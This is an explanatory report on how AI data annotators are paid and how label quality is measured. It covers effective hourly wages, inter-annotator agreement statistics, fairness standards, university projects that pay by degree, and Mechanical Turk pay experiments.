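# Paying data annotators by experience: fair wages and label quality in AI data work

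## How annotators are paid and how the quality of their labels is measured

Data annotators add labels, ratings, corrections or new text to data so that developers can use it to train or test AI systems. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides their work into three kinds of task: labelling (drawing a box around each person in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two chatbot answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). AI models now do some of the simpler labelling. For *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook, then used three language models to sort them by medical field. A doctor classified the 32 questions on which all three models differed, and ten doctors wrote the answers.

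Annotators' backgrounds vary widely, and their pay ranges from about one dollar to several hundred dollars an hour. Crowd workers find short tasks on open online platforms, usually without a credential check. They are fast and cheap, but *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) lists reasons to doubt their output, including precarious conditions, weak commitment and automated accounts posing as people. Expert annotators, such as radiologists or lawyers, are scarce and expensive, and clients may trust their labels too readily. Beck notes that researchers often count student annotators as laypeople, though a law student labelling contracts has more relevant training than a typical crowd worker.

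AI developers often work with annotators through another company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) identifies firms such as Scale AI and Mercor as suppliers of data to the companies that build models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic has said several platforms engage and manage the people who work on its projects. According to the documentation of *SAM 3* (2025), an image model from Meta, the research team wrote and revised the guidelines, checked the labels and met the vendor every week, while the vendor set the annotators' hourly wage. A developer can therefore know much more about the quality of its labels than about what the annotators earned.

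### Forms of pay

A piece rate is a fixed sum for each item. Ahmed and colleagues paid their doctors 20 taka for each answer and 5 taka for each rating of another doctor's answer. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, the rate at first rises with volume. Contributors who deliver 300 to 500 question-and-answer pairs earn 50 cents a pair, and those who deliver 1,201 to 2,000 earn 70 cents. Beyond 2,000 pairs, the rate falls to $50 for each additional thousand, or five cents a pair. Contributors may also choose co-authorship of the paper instead of money.

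Hourly pay covers time worked, whatever the output. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a dataset of contradictions between scientific peer reviews, paid annotators the hourly wage of a doctoral research assistant because the reviews varied too much in length and difficulty for a single price per item. A pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes on average, and annotators could work at most six hours a day. *GENDIS* (2026) paid its annotators of YouTube comments by experience, at a consultant's rate that depended on their country and consultant level.

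An accuracy bonus is extra pay for labels that match known or agreed answers. To check accuracy, a client typically mixes questions with known answers, called gold questions, into the ordinary work without telling annotators which ones they are. Where no answer key exists, the client may reward agreement with other annotators.

### The effective hourly wage

A piece rate tells an annotator nothing about hourly earnings until somebody measures the time. The effective hourly wage does so:

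effective hourly wage = total pay ÷ all hours spent, including unpaid training, searching and waiting

Suppose a client pays 25 cents an item and expects each item to take 75 seconds. At that pace, an annotator would label 48 items an hour and earn $12. An annotator labels 160 items and earns $40. Of these, 120 take the expected 75 seconds, but 40 are long and take three minutes each, so the labelling takes four and a half hours. Unpaid training takes another hour, and searching and waiting take half an hour. The effective wage is $40 ÷ 6, or $6.67 an hour. If the client then rejects 16 of the labels and withholds payment for them, the wage falls to $6 an hour, half the expected $12.

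Unpaid time lowers crowd workers' hourly wages. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed logs from 2,676 workers on Amazon's crowd-work platform who had installed a browser plug-in between 2014 and 2017. The median hourly wage for a stretch of work was $3.18 excluding gaps between tasks and $1.77 including gaps of up to a minute. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a later study of the same platform in which the median fell from $3.76 to $2.83 when the researchers included unpaid work.

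Even without unpaid work, a flat rate produces unequal hourly wages because people work at different speeds. *Fair Compensation of Crowdsourcing Work* (Salminen, Kamel and colleagues, 2022) examined three online surveys with 363 participants, all of whom had passed the attention checks. The tasks were questionnaires rather than labelling, but the pay worked in the same way. The researchers estimated a completion time from a pilot and set a fee close to the UK minimum wage. About a quarter of participants earned less than that minimum, but the share varied widely between surveys. In one survey, everybody earned more than the minimum because a task expected to take 15 minutes took fewer than six on average. In the most complex survey, 61 of 143 people (43%) earned less. The fee there was £2, and completion times ranged from a little over five minutes to almost 56, so hourly pay ranged from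 about £22 down to about £2. Part of the shortfall came from the fee itself, since £2 for the estimated 15 minutes amounts to £8 an hour, when the legal minimum was £8.72.

The obvious fix, which Salminen and colleagues suggest, is to check the times afterwards and top up the pay of anyone who earned less than the target hourly wage. They also suggest setting the fee high enough from the start that even a very slow worker, who takes the pilot's mean time plus three standard deviations, earns the target. With a mean of 15 minutes, a standard deviation of five and a target of $10 an hour, the fee would cover 30 minutes and come to $5, and most people would earn well over the target. Topping up costs less, but it rewards workers who learn to work slowly.

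The hourly pay of experts on piece rates also depends on how fast they work. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a doctor needed two to three minutes for each answer. At 20 taka an answer, that gives 400 to 600 taka an hour, compared with about 346 for a newly appointed government doctor. A doctor who took three and a half minutes per answer would have earned slightly less than the government rate, and Ahmed and colleagues do not mention time spent reading the instructions in their estimate.

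### Accuracy and agreement

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a trusted answer. An annotator who gets 45 of 50 gold questions right has an accuracy of 90%. The trusted answer usually comes from an expert, so the expert's mistakes affect the score. Most items have no trusted answer, which, as Harvey and colleagues point out, is why they need labeling.

Teams therefore have several people label the same items and calculate inter-annotator agreement, which is how often they give the same label. Suppose annotators A and B sort 100 comments into abusive and not abusive:

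| | B: abusive | B: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abusive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not abusive | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so raw agreement, Pₒ, is 0.80. Some of that is luck. If each had used "abusive" for a random 30% of comments, they would have agreed on "abusive" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and on "not abusive" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement, Pₑ, is 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

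κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers call anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that such thresholds are not universally accepted. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It has the practical advantage of working with any number of annotators and with missing data.

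Raw agreement and kappa are both hard to interpret when one label is very common. Ahmed and colleagues had two doctors judge whether each of 2,000 answers was adequate. Both said yes to 1,804, both said no to 4, and they disagreed on the other 192, so raw agreement was 90.4%. But each doctor said yes 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance was 90.5% and kappa was −0.011, even though the doctors were not guessing. With so few inadequate answers, neither measure can distinguish two careful judges from two people who approve nearly everything.

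A more serious problem is that annotators can agree and still be wrong. If the instructions for the 100 comments say nothing about sarcasm, both annotators might label the same ten sarcastic threats as harmless and get everything else right. Their kappa would be 1 and their accuracy 90%. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found something close to this in practice. They asked medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15, and nearly all the agreement was that a passage contained no error. A language model then flagged 389 passages in which the annotators had marked no error. When medical experts reviewed these and other doubtful passages, they found an error where the annotator had seen none in about 70% of comparisons,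 by far the most common result. Cecil and Freedman had picked the passages because something looked suspicious, so the rate for ordinary passages would be lower. The experts weren't perfectly reliable either, and disagreed on 22 of the 114 passages that two of them read.

Annotators can reach a respectable kappa and still agree on wrong labels. In a check for *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a dataset of misused scientific citations, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.763 on 15 items, and an expert then confirmed 83.3% of the labels on which they had agreed. Fifteen items are too few for a firm conclusion, but some gap between agreement and correctness is to be expected.

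Disagreement between annotators is poor evidence of careless work. Harvey and colleagues distinguish annotators' mistakes from other causes of disagreement, namely vague instructions, items that lack necessary information, questions that depend on personal values, and the choice of the wrong people for the task. They cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Where the instructions were at fault, annotators lost wages and the labels did not improve. A bonus for matching the majority has a similar flaw, since it penalises an annotator who correctly notices sarcasm that the others miss.

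### Why pay might change quality

An annotator on an hourly wage earns the same for careless work as for careful work, so effort may drop, a problem economists call moral hazard. A piece rate, which pays per label, discourages idleness but rewards speed. Doubling that rate would not necessarily improve quality, because a rushed label would still earn as much as a careful one. The higher rate is more likely to help if the client checks the work and can reject bad labels or dismiss annotators, who now have more to lose.

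An accuracy bonus rewards care, but it may have to be large to make care financially worthwhile. Suppose careful reading takes 15 extra seconds and raises the chance of a correct label from 80% to 90%. An annotator who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere values that time at five cents. If the annotator thinks only of money, the bonus must be over 50 cents a label, because the extra care adds only a tenth of the bonus to expected earnings. If only one item in ten is a gold question and the bonus depends on those alone, it must be over $5 for each. Few clients would pay that for a 25-cent task, so much of the care annotators take presumably comes from ordinary conscientiousness.

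Pay also affects who takes the work. Crowd workers choose tasks at a price the client has posted in advance, and a low price may attract mainly people with no better offer. This is adverse selection, because the client cannot tell good annotators from bad ones beforehand and the good ones have taken other work. A higher price attracts more people but does not help the client tell which of them are good. It will also attract people who paste the items into a chatbot, which two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees were already struggling to prevent.

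James reports that new annotators are less consistent and improve with feedback and repeated exposure. A project that keeps losing annotators therefore has to keep paying to train new ones. Hara and colleagues cite earlier work linking poor working conditions with low quality and high turnover, though the link does not show that the conditions caused either.

Finally, people respond to how they think an employer has treated them. They may stop caring about the hard items if they feel cheated, or take more care than a contract could specify if they feel well treated. However, James notes that heavy reliance on rewards can displace curiosity. None of these mechanisms helps with an item that lacks the information needed to label it.

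### Two senses of sensitive data

Data can be sensitive because disclosing it would harm the people it describes, as with medical records, or because it harms the people who have to work with it. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites violent imagery and conversations about trafficking children, which crowd workers have had to transcribe.

To protect the patients in the Bangladeshi medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues removed names and small place names, blurred photographs and reworded every post. They then searched Facebook and Google for 50 of the reworded posts, and none led back to the original. They also warned the doctors that the posts could be distressing and let them skip any they preferred not to answer. Under a piece rate, though, a doctor who reads a distressing post and then skips it earns nothing for reading it.

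Confidentiality limits who may see the data, which tends to rule out open platforms and lead clients to hire vetted people, who cost more. Distressing material carries no such restriction, so a client can offer it to whoever will accept the lowest rate.

### Standards of fair pay

Arguments about whether annotators' pay is fair draw on at least six standards. The least demanding is the legal minimum wage, which clients often don't have to pay annotators they hire as independent contractors. Only 4 of the 16 online work platforms that the Fairwork project rated in 2025 paid at least the local minimum, according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). A living wage is usually higher, and it also varies by place. The World Economic Forum's *What is a living wage* (2024) describes it as pay for normal working hours, without overtime, that gives workers and their families a decent standard of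 living.

Other standards compare one worker with another. Equal pay for equal work means that two people who produce the same labels receive the same money. Pay in proportion to skill allows differences, but only for skills relevant to the task, so a doctorate in chemistry would not justify higher pay for drawing boxes around cars. Another standard is to pay each person at least what they could have earned elsewhere in the same hour. The last standard, compensation for harm, would pay more to people who read distressing material, whatever their qualifications.

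Philosophers disagree about whether outside earnings belong on a list of moral standards for pay. Joseph Heath holds that the idea of a just wage is a mistake because wages exist to signal scarcity, not to reward contribution. Herzog replies in *Just Wages in Which Markets?* that power and institutions shape what markets pay. If Herzog is right, matching an annotator's outside earnings may repeat an existing injustice.

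The standards can conflict in an ordinary project. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians, seven from the United States and three from elsewhere, to judge whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician or needed a test. Three physicians judged each case and the majority view became the correct label, so every physician's judgement counted equally. If a similar project paid its American doctors $200 an hour and the others $100, the gap would be unfair by the standard of equal pay for equal work. It might be fair by the standard of outside earnings, if the American doctors gave up better-paid hours to take part. The project might lose the Americans if it paid everyone $100, and it would get fewer labels for the same budget if it paid everyone $200.

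Salminen and colleagues give both sides of the argument about whether pay should depend on location. The same fee is worth more where living costs are low, but the client receives the same work wherever the worker lives. Whether pay seems fair can therefore depend on whether it is compared with local wages or with wages in richer countries. The doctors in Ahmed and colleagues' study averaged 360 to 450 taka an hour across all their work. This was 4 to 30% more than a new government doctor earns in Bangladesh, but less than $4 at roughly 120 taka to the US dollar.

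## University projects that pay by degree: what students, doctoral researchers and crowd workers receive

A single project can apply several standards of fair pay at once. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tutors help students learn or simply give them answers. They took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and generated messages in which a student presses the tutor for shortcuts, such as the steps without the explanation. They then hired three groups of people to check the messages. The students in the messages are invented, so the data were not sensitive in either sense.

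| Annotators | Work | Hourly pay | Reason given for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 undergraduates | Check that the science is sound and the question realistic | $5 | Above the local minimum wage |
| 3 doctoral students | Judge whether each message tests the teaching failure it is meant to test | $15 | None |
| 24 crowd workers | Make a similar judgement from simpler instructions | $10 | The recruitment platform's guidelines on fair pay |

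The undergraduates attended nationally ranked technical universities and had at least two years of courses in their subject. The doctoral students had at least two years of teaching experience. Each message was meant to tempt a tutor into one of 11 kinds of harm, such as doing the student's thinking, and the doctoral students judged whether it did. Hazra and colleagues reserved this job for them because it requires some knowledge of learning theory. That explains why they hired doctoral students, but not why they paid them $15.

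The crowd workers did nearly the same job as the doctoral students, with plain-language definitions and two examples of each kind of harm. They all had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The undergraduates had not finished a degree and earned half as much as the crowd workers, but the difference in education alone doesn't explain the gap, because the undergraduates' rate was compared with a local minimum wage and the crowd workers' rate with a platform's guideline.

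Hazra and colleagues report that an undergraduate needed about 2.5 minutes to label a single message and six minutes for a longer conversation. At that pace, 150 messages and 100 conversations take 16.25 hours and earn about $81. Every annotator first had to read the guidelines, study worked examples, label practice items and pass a ten-question test. Hazra and colleagues mention paying only the doctoral students for this preparation. If the undergraduates were not paid for their 30 practice items and ten test questions, and each took 2.5 minutes, they effectively earned about $4.53 an hour, and less once reading time is included. For the crowd workers, Hazra and colleagues calculated the $10 hourly rate from the median completion time. If everyone received the same fee, the slower half earned less than $10 an hour.

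Agreement was highest among the undergraduates, who were paid the least. Their Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the doctoral students and 0.69 for the crowd workers. But the undergraduates had the most factual question, so their higher agreement does not show that they were the best annotators. The doctoral students and crowd workers are easier to compare, though their instructions and answer options differed, and only 30% of the doctoral students' items had a second reader. Apart from the entry tests, Hazra and colleagues did not check either group's labels against trusted answers, so the results cannot show whether the doctoral students' labels were worth 50% more.

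The rates themselves are uncertain, because Hazra and colleagues give higher figures in the same paper's ethics statement. They write that pay met or exceeded the recommended minimum in each region, and list $18 an hour for undergraduates, $25 for doctoral students and $15 for crowd workers. If they paid those rates, undergraduates earned more than crowd workers, and doctoral students earned about 1.4 times as much as undergraduates rather than three times. If those were the recommended minimums, each group earned $5 to $13 an hour less than its minimum. The lower figures appear alongside the details of recruitment, which is some reason to prefer them.

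### A university salary scale, then a fixed fee

A research team can use an existing pay scale instead of inventing a rate. For *From Variance to Invariance*, Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026) paid economics students on their university's scale for student assistants to label news articles about inflation. The students first identified the articles that explained what caused inflation. In those, they marked each cause, such as higher energy prices, and drew arrows to show what it increased or decreased. The publisher's licence didn't allow the team to release the articles, but the material was neither private nor distressing.

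Three student assistants took part in the pilot. The scale gave €13.52 an hour to assistants without a bachelor's degree and €15.21 to those with one, a premium of €1.69, or 12.5%. For the main study, the team hired four other students on short service contracts and paid each of them a fixed €912.60. Huang and colleagues converted this into an hourly wage by estimating the workload:

488 articles to sort × 4 minutes = 1,952 minutes

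104 articles to mark up × 10 minutes = 1,040 minutes

total = 2,992 minutes, or 49.87 hours

€912.60 ÷ 49.87 hours = €18.30 an hour

They state that this exceeds both the standard student wage and the national minimum wage by over €6 an hour. By their own figures, it exceeds the student wage by only €4.78 for a student without a degree and €3.09 for one with a degree. It exceeds Germany's minimum wage in 2024, the year of the pilot, by €5.89, since that wage was €12.41.

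The ten-minute estimate matters more, because marking up an article took about 15 minutes in the pilot. The calculation for the main study still uses the ten minutes that the team had originally expected. At 15 minutes per article, the work takes 58.5 hours and the wage falls to €15.59 an hour. The true figure may lie in between, because the team had added software that highlighted likely passages. The annotators said that it made the work easier, although they still had to add about 41% of the events themselves.

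The estimate also leaves out the group discussions that the annotators attended. The €912.60 fee equals 60 hours' pay at €15.21, the hourly rate for a student assistant with a degree, so anyone who spent more than 60 hours on the project earned less than that rate. If each article took 15 minutes, an hour and a half of meetings would have brought the total to 60 hours. Under the fixed fee, students were not paid for time beyond the estimate, as they would have been under an hourly contract.

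The fixed fee ended the degree premium, since all four students received the same amount. Huang and colleagues also hoped that paying above the scale would encourage high-quality labels. They could not test this because the annotators, the instructions and the order of the work changed between the pilot and the main study.

### Teaching-assistant pay, adjusted for quality

In *MRMR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tied a small part of pay to performance. They were building a test of how well search systems find documents relevant to difficult questions that include pictures, such as a microscope slide. The questions came from an existing public test, so the annotators saw no confidential records. The annotators were three of the researchers, seven undergraduates, ten master's students and four doctoral students. Most of the students worked in their own field.

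Zhang and colleagues report only one base rate, $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%, so a doctoral student in medicine apparently started at the same rate as an undergraduate in literature. They describe the pay as competitive with the average for teaching assistants at the annotators' universities.

Each annotator received about 50 questions, which took ten minutes each on average, so the whole job paid only about $58, and the adjustment was worth about $6. Zhang and colleagues recommended at most ten questions a day to keep the workload manageable, so an annotator who followed this advice earned less than $12 a day. They do not explain how they calculated the adjustment or whether it could reduce pay as well as raise it. If they paid for ten minutes a question regardless of the time taken, a 10% increase would have covered just one extra minute of care on each question.

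Paying for quality also requires somebody to judge it. Zhang and colleagues gave this job to validators, whom they did not choose by degree. In basic medicine, one validator was a third-year undergraduate, while a third-year doctoral student worked as an annotator. The judgements were often difficult. The team discarded documents when the annotator and a language model disagreed about their relevance, which removed 30 to 60% of documents, depending on the field. Adjusting pay based on such cases could easily penalise an annotator who was right.

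Agreement between annotators would also have been an unreliable basis for bonuses in the inflation project. Huang and colleagues compared the students' diagrams of causes in several ways. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.678 when two complete diagrams counted as a match if they shared a single link, but 0.127 when they had to be identical. The same work could therefore have earned different bonuses depending on the formula. Huang and colleagues also regard some of the disagreement as legitimate, because an article can support more than one reading.

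### Choosing a basis for pay

The three projects used five ways of setting a rate:

| Basis | Where used | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| University salary scale | Pilot by Huang and colleagues | Skill at the particular task |
| Degree or level of study | Doctoral students hired by Hazra and colleagues | Differences between people with the same degree |
| Local wage | Undergraduates hired by Hazra and colleagues; base rate of Zhang and colleagues | The value of the labels to the client |
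| Platform guideline | Crowd workers hired by Hazra and colleagues | Slow workers, when the fee follows the median time |
| Measured performance | Adjustment by Zhang and colleagues | Good work that the measure fails to recognise |

A salary scale lets students look up what they are owed, so they do not have to negotiate with a professor who may also grade them. It also keeps annotation pay in line with pay for other student jobs, so nobody loses money by choosing annotation over library work. Where no scale exists, a local wage serves a similar purpose, but a team that recruits in several countries has to decide which country's minimum wage should apply. Platform guidelines avoid part of that problem because they suit workers whose circumstances the researcher doesn't know. However, a platform depends on researchers as customers, so it has a reason not to set its guideline too high.

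Paying for measured performance comes closest to paying for what the client wants. It works best when there are many gold questions with undisputed answers, which are often hardest to find for expert judgements. When performance is measured poorly, a steady hourly rate with feedback seems safer than a bonus.

### Is a degree premium fair when the task is identical?

In the Hamburg-led inflation pilot, two students could have labelled the same article equally well, with one earning €13.52 an hour and the other €15.21. That is unfair if equal work deserves equal pay. A defender of the pay scale could argue that it covers all student assistants, many of whom do work that benefits from a degree, and that setting a separate rate for every task would be costly to administer and easy to manipulate. This argument is reasonable for a 12.5% premium but would be weak if one person were paid three times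 as much as another.

Larger premiums for a degree need a reason related to the work or to recruitment. Doctoral students may give up better-paid teaching to label data. They may also notice mistakes that others miss, in which case their labels are better even though the task is the same. But if the extra pay is for better labels, the team should treat them as better, for example by letting the doctoral student settle disagreements instead of giving every annotator an equal vote.

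The strongest objection to paying more for a degree is that a client can often test people instead. Hazra and colleagues tested both the doctoral students and the crowd workers, who had to judge ten examples in the same format and get at least eight right. The crowd workers' test used only the broad categories. Crowd workers who passed still earned two-thirds of the doctoral students' rate.

A ten-question test is a crude measure of accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting eight or more, and someone who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance. A pass therefore leaves much uncertainty about a person's accuracy, which a relevant degree may reduce. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to underpay an accurate crowd worker indefinitely, because a few hundred labels give the client much better evidence than a degree certificate. In a project with several stages,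 a rate for each stage, open to anyone who passes a decent test for it, would be easier to defend than a rate for each degree.

### Three students or one doctoral student?

Whether it is good value to pay more for a higher degree depends on how accurate each group's labels are. In a hypothetical project, students earn $5 an hour, doctoral students earn $15, everyone works at the same speed, and each label is either right or wrong. For the price of one doctoral student, the project can have three students label every item and use the majority label.

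Suppose that each student is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384), so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. A doctoral student working alone would have to be more accurate than that to be better value. A majority vote of five students would be right 94.2% of the time and cost $25.

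The calculation fails when students make the same mistakes. They may have taken the same course, or the instructions may mislead all of them in the same way. Suppose that 10% of items fool all three students, but that each is still right 80% of the time overall. On the other 90% of items, each student must then be right 88.9% of the time, and the majority is right on 96.6% of them. Across all items, the vote is right 0.9 × 0.966 = 86.9% of the time. With more such items, the benefit of voting disappears:

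| Items that fool all three students | Accuracy of one student | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 80% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the second and third students agree with the first on every item, so they do not improve the labels. Kappa is 1 even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. Hiring more students would not help, because they would make the same mistakes.

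A majority vote can even be less accurate than one student. Suppose every student gets the easy two-thirds of the items right but has only a 40% chance on each of the rest. One student is again right 80% of the time overall. The majority is right on only 35.2% of the hard items, so its overall accuracy is 78.4%.

Shared errors are a realistic worry in the projects above. When the doctoral students working for Hazra and colleagues rejected or doubted a category, the most common confusion was between the similar categories of doing the student's thinking and discouraging the student from checking their own work. A simplified definition that blurred the two could have led many crowd workers to the same wrong answer. Hazra and colleagues held group discussions to settle misunderstandings, as did Huang and colleagues, but such discussions can spread errors as well as correct them.

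Combining the two groups may be better than choosing between them. In the hypothetical project, two students label everything and a doctoral student decides only the items on which they disagree. If the students' errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4% and divided on 32%. Each hour's worth of items costs $5 + $5 + (0.32 × $15) = $14.80. If the doctoral student is right 90% of the time, including on the disputed items, the final labels are 92.8% accurate (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9), compared with 90% accuracy at $15 for the doctoral student alone. The real gain would be smaller because disputed items are likely to be harder than average, and the doctoral student would never see the errors that the students share. Comparisons in which experts and crowd workers label the same clinical material are better evidence of each group's accuracy.

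### How often researchers report pay

Nobody can say precisely how common these pay differences are, because many researchers leave pay out of their papers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited research on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They searched for 34 terms, such as "human annotation" and "crowdworker", in the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to 2025 at the field's main conferences and in one of its journals. Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 described annotation by people. Because one paper may use several groups of annotators, they counted each annotation task separately, which gave 2,667 tasks.

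Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, read every paper and filled in a form about each task, with details such as recruitment, expertise, training and pay. To test the model, academics filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two academics working separately matched each other (79.2%).

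Authors usually described how they had found their annotators (90.4% of tasks) and what expertise the annotators had (86.5%). They were much less likely to mention training (18.7%) or command of the language (24%). Kunilovskaya and colleagues list pay among the details that authors often omit, especially when people are judging a model's output rather than creating a dataset. Reporting in general improved between 2018 and 2021. The improvement slowed after 2022, even though the field's main professional association introduced a checklist that year asking authors about data, annotation and ethics.

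Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their figures may be optimistic, because papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract probably describe it more fully than others. They compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers, 1,085 of which contained usable descriptions of annotation. Where the two sets differed significantly, the average gap was about five percentage points, and neither set was consistently higher. They also stress that an author who does not mention pay may still have paid their annotators.

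The audit is more reliable on pay than on expertise. When two academics read the same paper, they agreed 84.5% of the time on whether the annotators had been paid (alpha 0.741), but only 52.1% on the annotators' level of expertise (alpha 0.353). The model's agreement with their final answers on expertise was little better. This is partly because authors describe expertise loosely. A student of a related subject counts as "medium" and a specialist as "high", but a doctoral student with teaching experience could be either. Any claim that the field is moving from crowd workers to experts therefore depends on an uncertain classification.

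Annotators may not have earned the hourly rate that a paper reports. Hazra and colleagues state a specific rate but give two incompatible sets of figures. Huang and colleagues also state one, but it depends on an optimistic estimate of how long the work took.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues classed annotation as free when authors or colleagues did it voluntarily, so the category can include salaried academics as well as volunteers with no income from the project. In their own checking exercise, for example, twelve academics, some of whom had also written the audit, labelled the 41 papers alongside their normal duties. Using standard German salary rates, the team valued the academics' time at about €6,300, or €87.50 for each of the 72 tasks. Running the language model on the full collection cost €8,300, or about €3.11 a task.

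## Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk: does higher pay buy better work?

The university projects changed the workers, the task and the pay at once, so they cannot show how a higher rate alone would affect the labels. An experiment can isolate the effect of pay by offering similar people different rates for the same task. Researchers have run many such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks where they can recruit hundreds of people quickly and cheaply.

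### How the platform works and what workers earned

A client posts a batch of tasks with a description and a price. Workers browse the listings, accept a task and either submit it or return it unfinished. The client approves or rejects submitted work. If the client rejects it, the worker isn't paid and their approval rating drops. This rating is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients have approved. More than a third of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs required a minimum rating, so a rejection can also disqualify a worker from future tasks. Clients can add a bonus to any task they approve.

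The logs cover 3.8 million tasks, most of them from late 2015 to late 2016. Only 4% of the workers averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, yet the average client paid $11.58 an hour. The figures differ because a few clients posted a huge number of low-paying tasks (one client posted 405,709), and because the clients' figure leaves out time that workers spent on tasks they never submitted. Wages also varied by type of work, with a median of $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos.

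Workers returned 13% of tasks unfinished, but those tasks took up 32% of the recorded working time. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, so a minority of very long ones account for most of that time. Some workers may have left their desks during these long tasks.

Experience brought higher pay only in some cases. Tasks that required a qualification, such as an approval rating or a location, had a median wage of $2.63 an hour, only slightly more than the $2.45 for tasks open to everyone. Tasks that required a minimum number of past approvals paid more, at $4.14. But half of the 111 workers who averaged more than the minimum wage had 12 or fewer tasks in the logs, so their high averages may come more from finding a few well-paid tasks by luck than from long experience.

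These wages are from about a decade ago. In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2023) write that researchers' worries about data quality grew after a "bot crisis" in 2018 and that older safeguards, such as a 95% approval rating, no longer work. Workers' pay expectations have also risen. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) cite a poll in which workers put fair pay slightly above the federal minimum wage, compared with an earlier norm of $6 an hour.

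### More money for every task

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments in which higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a sum against the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more thought the work was worth more, and they consistently named a fair price above what they had received, so a worker who got ten cents could feel as underpaid as one who got five. The form of payment did affect quality. A quota, which pays for a set quantity of work, produced better work for less money than a piece rate, which pays for each item.

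Other researchers tested whether a worthwhile purpose could improve quality where higher pay had not. Rogstadius and colleagues compared purpose and pay in 2011, using medical images, and Beck lists their experiment among several in which higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. Beck also describes a 2013 experiment by Chandler and Kapelner, who told one group of workers that their labels would help medical research, gave a second group no purpose, and told a third that the labels would be thrown away. Workers who saw the task as meaningful were more likely to take part, did more work and produced better labels. Telling workers the purpose costs the client nothing, which makes it useful but also a tempting substitute for wages.

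*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) compared workers in the United States and India. Accounts of its result conflict, so it is weak evidence either way on whether pay affects quality. Litman writes in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* that pay made no difference to the reliability of survey answers in either country. But in posts on Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, several readers describe the paper as evidence that pay does affect quality, at least once it approaches the minimum wage.

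Reliability is also a limited test of care, because it means giving consistent answers to related questions, and someone who ticks the same box throughout can look consistent. In a separate analysis of 30 studies on the platform, Litman found that low-paid workers abandoned more tasks and spent less time on each question. The comparison between countries is probably less relevant now. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, a guide for researchers who hire on the platform, notes that Amazon stopped registering new international workers in late 2012 and that their numbers have apparently fallen since.

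### Paying for accuracy

The most detailed experiments compared higher flat pay with accuracy bonuses. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 deliberately inserted spelling errors. All the workers accepted the task for 50 cents. The researchers then offered a third of them no extra pay, a third an unconditional extra $1, and the rest an extra $1 if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found.

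Both offers improved the work by the same amount, with workers finding on average 1.3 more errors than those without extra pay. But the accuracy bonus added less than half as much to the cost as the unconditional dollar, bringing it to 97 cents a worker rather than $1.50, because just under half of the workers earned the bonus.

Ho and colleagues also told half of the workers that they were guaranteed the basic 50 cents if they found at least one error. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors. Fear of rejection therefore improved the work about as much as tripling the pay did. Among workers who could earn the accuracy bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference.

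Ho and colleagues explain these results with a simple model in which workers choose the level of quality that maximises

expected benefit = (base pay × chance of approval) + (bonus × chance of earning it) − cost of effort

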